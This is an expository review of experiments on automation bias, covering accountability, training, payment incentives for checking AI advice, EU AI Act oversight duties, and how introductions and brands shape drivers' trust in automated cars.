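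The students' questionnaire answers suggested why accountability might do this. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map missed more unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong directives (0.66). But they answered after the flights, so some may have been describing how they had just behaved rather than a belief that had caused it.

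### Answering for accuracy

In a flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made groups of participants accountable for different aspects of their work and compared them with a group that was not accountable. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the automated aid's recommendations more and showed less automation bias. Accountability for other aspects of their work did not bring the same benefit.

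This is to be expected when several tasks compete for attention. A student who must justify how accurately she responded to the gauges has a reason to look at them. If she must justify only how well she kept the circle on target, it makes sense to watch the circle and leave the gauges to the aid, which is almost always right. That kind of accountability could even increase automation bias. The same may happen at work, for example when a manager holds an insurance clerk accountable for the number of claims she closes per hour, which discourages her from checking the software's recommendations.

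The experimenters chose who would be accountable and for what, so the experiment is good evidence that accountability for accuracy can reduce automation bias in students doing this kind of task. It is weaker evidence about people who are already accountable for their work.

### Pilots who felt accountable

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) summarises parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. In both, participants who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors than those who did not. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports a similar result for people who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance.

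These comparisons divide people by how accountable they felt, which may differ from what the experimenters had told them. In the group's 1998 study, professional pilots flew simulated scenarios in cockpits with modern electronic displays, and the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But when the researchers later regrouped the pilots by how accountable they said they felt, those who felt accountable had double-checked more and made fewer errors.

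The second result is a correlation, because nobody had randomly assigned pilots to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, without the feeling causing the checking. Or a pilot may say she felt accountable because she had just caught several failures. The pilots' memories were also unreliable. When they described how they had made their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues that they expected but that had not been present.

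So the correlation does not show that an airline could reduce errors by making pilots feel more accountable. The randomised comparison tests this more directly, and it found no significant benefit. Perhaps the pilots' training and licences already made them feel as accountable as they were going to, and an experimenter's instruction added nothing. Or perhaps the instruction did make them feel more accountable but did not change what they did. A better test would give a random half of the pilots a treatment known to make people feel more accountable, then compare all the pilots in both halves, including those the treatment did not affect.

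### Accountability with a poor aid

For the thesis, Wilkins searched for published experiments on accountability and automation and found only two to cite. One was the flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. The other, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), tested whether accountability helps more when an aid is poor. Fifty-two undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task, in which a mistake could mean firing on their own side or failing to recognise an enemy. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time, and only some of the students were held accountable.

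Students with the 60% reliable aid made more identification errors than those with the 80% reliable aid, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. Shah and Bliss suggest that accountability may protect people from an unreliable aid. This is plausible, since someone who expects to explain a mistake has more reason to look at the target herself. But the difference could also disappear if accountability made people with the better aid do worse, for example by rejecting good advice they feared having to defend. And if the students were evenly divided, each combination of reliability and accountability had only 13 people, too few to show convincingly that no difference remained.

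An experimenter was present in all of these studies, and people tend to comply with authority. To remove that influence, Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected to be interviewed about their decisions afterwards, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in how many resources they shared and in both players' scores. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was the study's measure of accountability, or in any of six workload ratings.

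The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of an interview. People who believe that nobody is recording a game have less reason than usual to try hard, so the difference between the groups may reflect their lack of effort as much as the other group's accountability. Sharing resources with a partner also differs from checking its advice. Wilkins adds that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, which matters to an employer who wants operators to keep checking for years.

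### A colleague, a lesson and a prompt

Many workplaces rely on a second person to catch what the first misses. Skitka tested this with the same flight task and 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew as pilot. The other, as co-pilot, helped watch for events and worked through multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directives.

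The experiment also compared three kinds of training. The experimenters told one group that they *could* check the aid's directives against the instruments, and told a second group that they *must* check them. They also told a third group to check every directive, and taught them about automation bias, including what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. For half of all participants, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with each directive.

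| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 |
| Must check | 3.31 |
| Lesson on automation bias, and must check | 2.59 |

Only the lesson on automation bias clearly reduced commission errors. Having a co-pilot, seeing the word "Verify" or being told to check made no detectable difference. The students who got the lesson had the same duty to check as those who were only told to check, so the explanation of how people come to overrely on automation was apparently what helped. But they still followed 43% of the wrong directives, even though they had accurate instruments in front of them.

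None of the measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. In their published account of the crew experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick likewise report that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This is probably because a directive reminds the operator that there is something to check. To catch an event that the aid has missed, she has to keep looking at the gauges without a reminder, which is hard while she is also using the joystick. In the terms used for alarms, the lesson made students' compliance more selective but did not change their reliance on silence.

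The second person may not have helped because the co-pilots had sums to do and each member of a pair could assume that the other was watching. Skitka cites research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone, including an experiment in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors in detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. With 48 crews of each size, the flight experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit, such as half an error fewer per crew.

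### Choosing job applicants

Kupfer and colleagues applied these ideas from aviation to personnel selection. They asked 93 people at the University of Graz, nearly all of them students, to imagine that they worked in human resources. Participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants for a job as head of marketing, then did the same for a job managing a psychosocial facility. A dashboard rated how well each applicant suited the job. The researchers told one of the groups that the dashboard was a product of artificial intelligence.

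In each task, the dashboard contained three deliberate errors. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise the Austrian academic title "Magister". The opening page gave no sign of these errors. To find them, participants had to open an applicant's profile, which linked to detailed pages on education, abilities and personality. A further page contained the applicant's conversation with a chatbot about personality.

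The experimenters randomly assigned participants to one of three instructions:

- General information explained what the dashboard showed and how to move around it.
- Information about system errors added how the software produced its ratings, warned that similar systems had made errors, and said it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding.
- Information about responsibility added that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision, that participants were therefore obliged to check the ratings, and that they were responsible for the selection. It also announced questions about their reasoning afterwards.

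Within each group, half the participants saw a single percentage for each applicant on the opening page. The others saw separate five-point ratings for education, abilities and personality.

The warning about errors led to some additional checking. In the first task, participants who read it visited an average of 15.2 detailed profile pages, compared with 8.3 for those given only general information and 10.5 for those told about their responsibility. In the second task, they spent 32 seconds on the chatbot conversations, compared with 15 seconds for the general-information group and 18 seconds for the responsibility group. The responsibility instruction had no significant effect on any measure of checking.

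Extra checking did not lead to better choices, however. Participants chose, on average, this many of the five best applicants:

| Instruction | Marketing job | Psychosocial facility |
|---|---|---|
| General information | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| System errors | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Responsibility | 4.16 | 4.19 |

None of these differences was significant. But participants who had read the warning rated their own decisions more highly than those given general information did (4.26 against 3.72 on a five-point scale), although their decisions were not detectably better. An employer who asked recruiters whether the warning had improved their decisions would get a misleading answer.

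The task was easy, which left little room for improvement. In the second task, the significant increase in checking was in the chatbot conversations, which could not reveal the planted errors. In the first task, participants who had read the warning spent less time on the applicants' main profile pages (121 seconds) than those given general information (234 seconds). Kupfer and colleagues made many such comparisons, so a few of the significant differences could be due to chance.

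As with the pilots, participants who checked more performed better, but an instruction that increased checking did not measurably improve performance. The correlations between checking the profile pages and choosing better applicants were 0.28 to 0.49, perhaps because careful people both open more pages and choose well. The experimenters also excluded four participants for finishing both tasks unusually quickly. This could have hidden some automation bias, because these may have been the people most inclined to accept the ratings unchecked.

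Both the warning about errors and the responsibility instruction told participants to check, and the warned group differed less from the responsibility group than from the group given only general information. The experiment therefore does not establish that warnings work and responsibility does not. Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effect of responsibility. In earlier research, people performed better when they were responsible for how they reached a decision, but not when they were responsible for its outcome. People in experiments also generally expect to be evaluated, so those given only general information may have felt responsible too.

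The responsibility group did agree more strongly with the statement that they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible under data protection law. But only that group had read about the law, so the statement could hardly measure how responsible the others felt.

How the dashboard summarised its data made little difference. People who saw a single percentage spent less time on the opening page (106 seconds against 181 in the first task), but they checked the other pages about as much and chose equally well. Kupfer and colleagues advise against such highly aggregated scores, but the evidence is weak, since people may have left the page sooner because it held less to read.

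### Awareness as a legal requirement

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment as a high-risk use. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to remain aware of automation bias, understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

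These duties were due to apply to systems used in recruitment from August 2026. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules.

The lesson on automation bias in Skitka's crew experiment is the closest test of whether awareness of the bias reduces errors. It cut the number of wrong directives that students followed by about a third but did not reduce omission errors. In recruitment, the equivalent of an omission error is a good applicant whom the software ranks near the bottom and whose file nobody opens. A recruiter who knows about automation bias may look carefully at the applicants the system recommends and still miss a good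 one it ranked low.

The students also had advantages that many overseers lack. Their instruments were always right, and they could tell at a glance whether the aid had made a mistake. They heard the lesson shortly before a single session, whereas Article 14 concerns people who must *remain* aware, perhaps after months in which they have noticed no errors. These experiments don't show that awareness lasts that long, or that it is enough when checking a recommendation means reading a whole application.

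The article's other requirements may therefore do more than awareness alone, if employers give overseers the time and evidence to act on them. Kupfer and colleagues recommend regularly reminding recruiters that the system can fail. They also suggest planting deliberate errors in its output and pointing out the ones recruiters miss, because experiencing failures can affect behaviour more than hearing about them. To address omission errors, the planted cases would have to include good applicants with low ratings, because recruiters who check only the system's recommendations would never see them.

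## Paying people to be accurate

Accountability gives operators more reason to avoid mistakes by making them explain their mistakes to someone. Paying for accuracy can also give them a reason, without requiring an explanation. It also lets an experimenter calculate which behaviour would earn the most and compare it with what people do.

### When following an alert pays

An operator who hears an alert can respond to it or ignore it. If she responds when nothing is wrong, she bears the cost of a needless response, *C*(needless). If she ignores a real event, she bears the cost of a missed one, *C*(missed). The chance that the event is real is the alert's positive predictive value, or PPV. Responding therefore costs her (1 − PPV) × *C*(needless) on average, and ignoring the alert costs her PPV × *C*(missed). Responding is cheaper when

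PPV × *C*(missed) > (1 − PPV) × *C*(needless)

which rearranges to

PPV > *C*(needless) / (*C*(needless) + *C*(missed))

Whether an operator should respond to the aid whose alerts are correct 32% of the time depends on what each error costs. If a needless response costs 1 and a missed event costs 10, the threshold for responding is 1/11, or about 9%, so she should respond. If both errors cost 1, the threshold is 50%, so she should ignore the alert. Over 1,000 cases, the aid gives 45 correct alerts and 95 false ones. Responding to all of them costs 95 in both scenarios, while ignoring them all costs 450 in the first and 45 in the second.

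The same aid can therefore warrant opposite behaviour under two payment schemes, so an operator's behaviour can't be classed as overreliance or disuse without knowing how much each error costs. Paying a fixed sum for every correct decision isn't neutral either. Operators then lose the same amount for missing an event as for responding to a false alarm, so they earn most by ignoring any alert that is more likely to be false than true. If missed events cost their employer far more than false alarms do, this scheme rewards operators for ignoring some alerts they should act on.

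Roulston and Smith apply this kind of reasoning to the boy who cried wolf. Villagers who run to help lose *C*, the value of the work they leave, whether or not there is a wolf. Villagers who stay at home when there is one lose *L*, the value of the sheep it takes. Running is worthwhile if the chance of a wolf is above *C*/*L*. (This is the same threshold as before, since a villager who wrongly stays at home loses *L* but saves *C*, a net loss of *L* − *C*.) If the sheep are worth twenty times the lost work, the villagers should keep running even when nine cries in ten are false.

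### When checking pays

Operators can often check an alert or a recommendation before acting on it. Checking pays when

chance the advice is wrong × chance of catching the error × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose a clerk's software is wrong in 10% of cases, she notices half of its errors when she reads the file, and each error she lets through costs her £2. Reading a file saves her 0.10 × 0.5 × £2 = 10p on average, so it is worth doing only if she values the time and effort at less than 10p. Doubling the charge for errors would raise the saving to 20p, but if she could not recognise errors, reading would save her nothing, whatever the charge. Any loss from mistakenly rejecting good advice also reduces the benefit. Checking takes time and effort even when the advice is right, as it does for a programmer who reads each of a coding agent's permission prompts.

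Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, derives when an operator should check an alert, assuming that a check always reveals the truth. Checking has to be better than either following or ignoring the alert without a check, so it is worthwhile only for alerts of intermediate predictive value. If a correct decision earns 1, an error loses 1 and a check costs 0.5, the operator should ignore alerts with a predictive value below 25%, follow those above 75%, and check the ones in between. Lowering the cost of a check widens this middle range, and a high enough cost eliminates it.

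### How closely people follow the rule

Schuler compared the behavior of 125 students, 25 in each of five groups, with this optimum. They did 100 trials of the drone task that Du and colleagues had used, in which checking the detector against the photographs meant leaving the tracking display. On each trial, students could earn up to 10 points for tracking and up to 5 for a correct decision about the threat, but nothing for a wrong decision. They received $20 plus a performance bonus of $2.50 to $10. They did not know how accurate the detector was, but they learned after every trial whether their decision had been right.

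Schuler estimated that checking the photographs lowered a student's score by 3.97 points, the difference in tracking scores between trials with and without a check. Checking was therefore never worthwhile, because it gained at most 2.5 points, even when an alert was as likely to be false as true. Since missing a threat and reporting a false one lost roughly the same number of points, the best strategy was to comply with every alert if more than half were correct and ignore every alert otherwise. Students should also have accepted every silence, since at least 75% of silences were correct in all groups.

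The table shows what students did with alerts in the last 25 trials.

| Alerts that were correct | Best response | Complied without checking | Ignored without checking | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Ignore | 6% | 36% | 59% |
| 33% | Ignore | 18% | 28% | 54% |
| 46% | Ignore | 29% | 5% | 65% |
| 57% | Comply | 53% | 7% | 40% |
| 67% | Comply | 54% | 2% | 44% |

Students moved towards the best strategy as they gained experience, in all groups but one. Unchecked compliance fell in the two groups with the worst alerts and rose in the two with the best. In the group whose alerts were correct 46% of the time, it rose from 15% to 29% when it should have fallen. This mistake had little effect on their scores, because ignoring an alert earned 2.7 points on average and complying earned 2.3. Those students also heard only 52 alerts, too few to tell an accuracy of 46% from one of 50%.

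Students departed further from the optimum in how often they checked. In the first 25 trials, 59 of the 125 students checked at least 90% of alerts, and in the last 25 trials, 45 still did. However, Schuler's estimate of how many points students lost by checking is probably too high. Students tracked better and checked less as the experiment went on, so the trials with checks came disproportionately from the early period, when tracking scores were low anyway. If each check lost them 2 points, checking would have been the best response to alerts that were correct 46% or 57% of the time. It would still have lost points overall for the group with the worst alerts, where it gained at most 0.9 points.

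Schuler also pooled the results of published experiments in which operators had a second task. For every 10-point rise in the predictive value of alerts, unchecked compliance rose by about 7 points and checking fell by about 5. On average, people went from mostly checking to mostly following when about 70% of alerts, or about 60% of silences, were correct. The formula implies a sudden switch at a threshold, but the average could still change gradually if each person switched at a different point, because people differ in how much they mind checking.

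Another possible cause is probability matching, in which people comply with alerts about as often as the alerts are correct. This earns less than a consistent response. If 67% of alerts are correct, someone who complies with all of them is right 67% of the time, while someone who complies with a random 67% is right only about 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²).

People also seem to react more strongly to misses than to false alarms. Schuler describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) in which lowering the predictive value of alerts from 90% to 70% reduced unchecked compliance by about a quarter. Lowering the predictive value of silence from 98% to 93% reduced unchecked reliance on silence by as much. This is sensible if a missed event does much more harm than a needless response, as it does in most workplaces.

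### Paying people to think for themselves

If checking is costly, people who follow wrong advice may be making a reasonable choice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, developed this cost-benefit account in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. They argued that people choose strategically whether to engage with an AI's explanation, weighing the effort against the benefit. People relied on the AI less when its explanation was simpler than the task and when a correct answer earned more money, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*

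Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put the choice into a formula. A person can accept the AI's answer or solve the problem herself, which takes effort worth *λ*. A correct answer earns *γ* and a wrong one costs *β*. She does best to accept when

*P*(AI correct) ≥ *P*(she is correct) − *λ* / (*γ* + *β*)

Suppose a worker earns 6p for a correct answer and loses nothing for a wrong one, and solving a problem herself takes effort worth 1p to her. Avoiding that effort is worth 1/6 of the reward, which offsets a drop in accuracy of about 17 percentage points. If she would be right 80% of the time on her own, she does better to accept any answer that is at least 63% likely to be right. Her employer, who does not bear the effort, would call it overreliance to accept answers less than 80% likely to be right. Doubling the reward would halve the 17-point gap. The employer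 could also close it with a bonus for correct answers that she works out herself. A bonus of 1.25p would be enough, because she would earn it 80% of the time and so recover 1p on average.

Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses with 180 online workers, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. The workers saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose to classify the image themselves. The experimenters randomly assigned 60 people to each of three payment schemes, all with the same maximum of £1.80:

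- The baseline scheme paid 6p for any correct answer.
- The static scheme paid 3p for any correct answer and another 3p if the worker had chosen to classify the image.
- The dynamic scheme paid 3p for any correct answer and another 6p if the worker had chosen to classify the image, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

| | Baseline | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
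| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI outperforms people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer outright, but barely changed overall accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point gain under the dynamic scheme as highly significant (*t* = 5.04). But they give its size as 0.09 standard deviations, which with 60 people in each group should produce a *t* of about 0.5, far below the usual cut-off of 2. Even the 7-point gain on images where people outperform the AI, at 0.25 standard deviations, would give only about 1.4. Their analysis seems to have counted far more independent observations than there were people. The fall in outright acceptance is so large that it would remain significant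 after correcting for this, but the gains in accuracy might not.

Some of that fall was also only apparent, because the bonus did not require workers to disagree with the AI. They could choose to classify an image themselves and then enter the answer the AI had just shown them. The rate at which workers chose to classify an image and gave the AI's answer was 45% under the static scheme, 32% under the dynamic scheme and 17% in the baseline group. Some of these matches must have been honest agreement, but several workers wrote that they had entered the AI's answer this way to get the bonus. This would explain how workers under both bonus schemes became more accurate on images where the AI was better than people, even though they accepted far fewer of its answers on those images.

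The dynamic scheme shows that people can respond to pay one decision at a time. Its workers accepted the AI's answer on 10% of images that carried a bonus and on 45% of those that did not. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos offer a rival account, that people rarely examine each recommendation and instead form general rules about when to follow an AI. The workers did not treat every image the same way, but they could still have been following a simple rule, such as "classify it if there is a bonus", without thinking hard about the AI's answer.

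### Higher stakes and wrong advice

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which the 3,132 participants could decline to answer, unlike the workers in Holstein and colleagues' study. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, chosen because a particular language model nearly always got them wrong. In the first two experiments, which did not pay participants for accuracy, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6% and 3%.

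The other three experiments added stakes for half the participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. By the same threshold formula, answering earns money on average only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Study 2 explained the payments once, Study 3 repeated them with every question, and Study 4 also displayed the AI's answer automatically instead of on request. Each cell below gives the result without stakes, then with them.

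| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (812 people) | 17%; 21% | 1%; 2% | 28%; 33% | 10%; 17% |
| Study 3 (843 people) | 32%; 41% | 2%; 8% | 28%; 27% | 11%; 16% |
| Study 4 (853 people) | 35%; 39% | 1%; 7% | 27%; 27% | 7%; 14% |

Having money at stake made people with AI advice more accurate in all three studies. Where people could choose whether to consult the AI, those with money at stake consulted it on fewer questions (4.9 instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3). The gain in accuracy more likely came from people rejecting some of the advice in favour of what they remembered than from looking answers up elsewhere. The experimenters did not record outside searches, but in Studies 3 and 4 stakes did not improve accuracy among people without AI, who had just as much reason to search.

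Stakes raised the rate at which people declined questions by a few points with or without AI advice, but the rate with AI stayed far lower. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of stakes, but they found no sign that it did in any of the three studies. On the averages from Study 4, a participant with money at stake would lose about 39 cents over the six questions with AI advice and about 4 cents without it, while declining every question would have cost nothing.

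The confidence ratings in Study 2 suggest why people kept answering. Participants with AI advice and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, barely lower than the 75.9 of those with nothing at stake. Under these payments, someone who believes an answer is 73% likely to be right should give it. Participants' mistake was believing their answers were that likely to be right. The stakes gave them a reason to doubt the advice but didn't help them tell which advice was wrong. The experiments were also an unusually hard test because the AI was almost always wrong, and people used to good answers from such systems had little warning of that.

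### A bonus for fact-checkers

Developers of language models employ human raters to judge whether a model's statements are true, and increasingly give them AI assistance. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested whether a bonus would make raters use such assistance better. Raters used web searches to judge sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. Some had no AI assistance. Others saw search results and quotations selected by an AI fact-checker, and another group also saw its reasoning and verdicts. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

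Raters offered the bonus earned an extra payment equal to their hourly rate if they judged at least six sentences and got at least 80% right. The bonus did not significantly change overall accuracy. Raters working alone were 67.3% accurate without the bonus and 68.9% with it, while those with quotations were 73.3% accurate without it and 72.4% with it. Accuracy was also slightly lower with the bonus among raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts.

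With the bonus, raters working alone improved from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the AI fact-checker had got wrong, though with so many comparisons this could be chance (*p* = 0.049). Raters who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts did much worse on these sentences than raters working alone, with or without a bonus. Jain and colleagues define overreliance as this gap. The bonus did not reduce it, and if anything the gap was larger with the bonus, partly because the raters working alone had improved.

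An all-or-nothing bonus rewards extra care unreliably. Suppose a rater judges 14 sentences in an hour, about the average in these experiments. If she is right 70% of the time, her chance of getting at least 80% right is about 16%. If extra care raises her accuracy to 75%, her chance rises to about 28%, so the care earns her, on average, about 12% of an hour's pay. A rater may not notice this incentive, because most careful people still miss the bonus. The assisted groups with a bonus also worked a week later than those without one, which makes small differences harder to interpret.

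The bonus offer did lead raters to make more effort. Those who received it spent longer on each sentence, by about the same amount whatever assistance they had, but they were not detectably more accurate.

### Why money helps in some tasks and not others

These results are consistent if we consider each term of the checking rule separately. Pay increases the loss that a person avoids by catching an error, but it does not make checking easier or errors easier to recognise. More pay can lead people to check the AI's answer to a maze because anyone willing to trace the route can see whether the exit is right, and a simple explanation makes tracing quicker.

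In sentence fact-checking, by contrast, the raters' extra time suggests that the bonus made checking worthwhile to them, but their chance of catching an error may have stayed low. The AI had already found evidence for its verdict and explained it, and a rater who studied that explanation more carefully could simply become more convinced. This is the kind of commission error in which people look at the evidence without recognising the problem. Only raters working alone, who saw no wrong explanation, seemed to do better on the difficult sentences when offered a bonus. The film questions fall between the two tasks, because some participants knew enough to override the AI once money was at stake, but most could not tell from a fluent answer that it was invented.

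Pay may also have less effect on people who already distrust an aid. In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf gave people advice from two AI partners in a pattern-learning task. They found that a monetary incentive affected how much people relied on the more reliable partner, but had little or no effect on how much they relied on the less reliable one. Perhaps people were already scrutinising the less reliable partner's advice, even without the incentive.

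To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to record whether people checked and, when they did, whether they recognised the error. If pay makes people check more often but they still miss the error, they need better evidence or training. If pay does not make them check more often, the payment is too small or checking takes too much effort.

The results also depend on what the payment rewards. Marcoccia and colleagues paid for correct answers regardless of who came up with them, which gave people no reason to reject advice they believed. Holstein and colleagues paid extra for work done without the AI, which compensated people for their effort but also rewarded them for pretending they hadn't used it. An employer might instead pay operators for each wrong recommendation they catch. If there is no penalty for rejecting a correct one, operators will earn the most by rejecting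 every recommendation.

Charging people for rejecting good advice prevents blanket rejection, and the threshold formula shows how large the charge must be. If catching an error earns *b* and rejecting good advice costs *c*, rejection pays whenever the chance that the advice is wrong exceeds *c* / (*b* + *c*). For software that is wrong in 10% of cases, blanket rejection breaks even when *b* is nine times *c*. Kupfer and colleagues suggest planting errors in the software's output. If an employer does this, pays a recruiter £9 for each one she finds, and a tenth of all recommendations are wrong, the employer would need to charge her more than £1 for each good recommendation she rejects.

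## Introductions and product names in automated driving

How much people rely on the automation in their own cars depends on their experience with it and on what they have learned about it from the salesperson, the manual, the news and the system's name. They have no manager to answer to and get no bonus for catching the automation's mistakes.

How closely a driver needs to watch the road depends on the kind of system. SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (a car that drives itself in all conditions). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car does all the driving in suitable conditions, and the driver can do something else but must be ready to take over. Playing a game on a tablet is therefore misuse at Level 2 but can be acceptable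 at Level 3.

### Raising or lowering trust before a drive

Small changes to driver training could help people rely on automation to the right degree, according to *Driver Research*, a blog post by the simulator company FAAC. The post cites an experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), in which forty people took a 17-minute motorway drive in a simulated Level 3 car. Beforehand, one group received introductory information meant to raise trust in the system, and the other received information meant to lower it.

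Drivers faced three situations during the trip and had another task to do in between. In the first and third, nothing was seriously wrong, and they could take over or let the car keep driving. In the second, they had to take over to avoid hitting an obstacle.

| Measure | Trust-promoting group compared with trust-lowering group |
|---|---|
| Reported trust | Higher, by a medium-sized difference |
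| Gaze | Less on the road and instruments, more on the other task |
| Optional take-overs | Odds 3.65 times higher in the first situation, 5 times higher in the third |
| Time to take over in the critical situation | 1.15 seconds longer |
| Smallest time to collision | 0.93 seconds shorter |
| Collisions | 6 drivers, compared with none |

The smallest time to collision measures how close the driver came to the obstacle, in seconds left before impact. Drivers in the trust-promoting group took 1.15 seconds longer to respond, and a car at 120 km/h travels about 38 metres in that time.

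This effect on behaviour is much larger than those Barg-Walkow and Rogers found when they misstated an aid's accuracy, or Li and colleagues found when they reworded a reliability statement. The drive was short, though, and Mayer and colleagues also found that descriptions affected younger adults most in the first twenty minutes. Drivers in the trust-promoting group were not necessarily breaking any rule by looking away, since a Level 3 car allows it, but they were less prepared when they had to drive.

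The experiment's abstract reports higher odds of optional take-overs in the trust-promoting group, which is puzzling because drivers who trust a system more should overrule it less. The odds ratio of 5 is large. If a quarter of one group took over (odds of 1 to 3), 62.5% of the other group did (odds of 5 to 3). The abstract's wording may have reversed the comparison, or drivers who had been absorbed in the other task may have looked up, been startled and taken the wheel. Until this is explained, the optional take-overs are poor evidence that the trust-promoting introduction made drivers more willing to let the car drive itself.

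The collisions are easier to interpret. If the experimenters split the drivers evenly at random and the introductions made no difference, all six collisions would fall in the same group only about 2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But with twenty drivers in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The true collision rate could plausibly be between 12% and 54% after the trust-promoting introduction, and as high as 17% after the other one.

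A larger experiment would narrow those ranges but leave other questions open. No group received a neutral introduction, so the comparison can't show whether one message made drivers careless, the other made them careful, or both. Each driver met only one critical situation, so the experiment can't distinguish a driver who would usually react late from one who happened to look away at the wrong moment. The drivers were also in no danger in the simulator, and they had far less time to form their own opinion of the system than an owner who has driven the same car for six months.

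Ordinary news coverage may affect trust less than an introduction designed to raise or lower it. In *Trust in Automation as a Matter of Media Influence and Experience*, Feldhütter, Gold and colleagues had people aged 21 to 28 read two newspaper articles about automated driving and watch a video, then ride in a simulator for 45 minutes. Average trust rose from about 4.9 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale after the articles and video, and stayed there after the drive. The increase was small enough to be due to chance.

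The analysis included only 28 people, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The material was also deliberately neutral. One article covered the risks and the other described a journalist growing more confident during a ride, so their effects may have cancelled out. The experimenters had already explained the system's capabilities and limits before participants first rated their trust, which left participants less to learn from the articles.

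### Test results and car brands

Buyers usually know who made a car before they know how well its automation works. *Two Routes to Trust Calibration* (Kraus, Forster and colleagues, 2019) compared the influence of these two kinds of information in an online study of 519 people. Participants read a one-page report of an imaginary test that showed a Level 3 system to have either high or low reliability, and they learned which car maker had produced the system. The researchers had grouped six makers by reputation into below average, average and above average.

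Both the test report and the brand affected trust. The study's title refers to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion in which people either weigh the content of a message or use a shortcut, such as the reputation of its source. As the theory predicts, the test report had more influence on people who scored high on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

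A brand's reputation may be some guide to a new system's quality, so using it is not necessarily a mistake, but it does not indicate when the system will fail. Trusting a car because of its brand gives a driver no more reason to be wary in fog than on a clear day, a problem Lee and See call low specificity. The experiment measured only trust ratings and involved no driving, so it does not establish that a respected brand makes drivers watch the road less.

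### A malfunction that drivers expected

Manufacturers might worry that telling drivers about faults will discourage them from using the system. Two simulator experiments at Ulm University tested how a fault affects trust and whether an explanation beforehand changes that effect.

In the first experiment, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while riding in a Level 3 car that overtook other vehicles automatically. They rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each overtake. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned midway through the drive, then slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. The second experiment repeated this with 47 people, some of whom learned in advance that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. They also experienced such a stop during practice. The others learned only that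 the car had a safe mode for malfunctions.

| Drivers who met a malfunction | Trust before | Just after | After further driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no explanation | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second experiment, no explanation | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Second experiment, explanation and practice | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust fell after an unexplained malfunction but recovered within one or two more manoeuvres. Drivers who knew what could go wrong hardly lowered their ratings. Pilots who knew about their display's flaws had reacted similarly in the experiment by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu.

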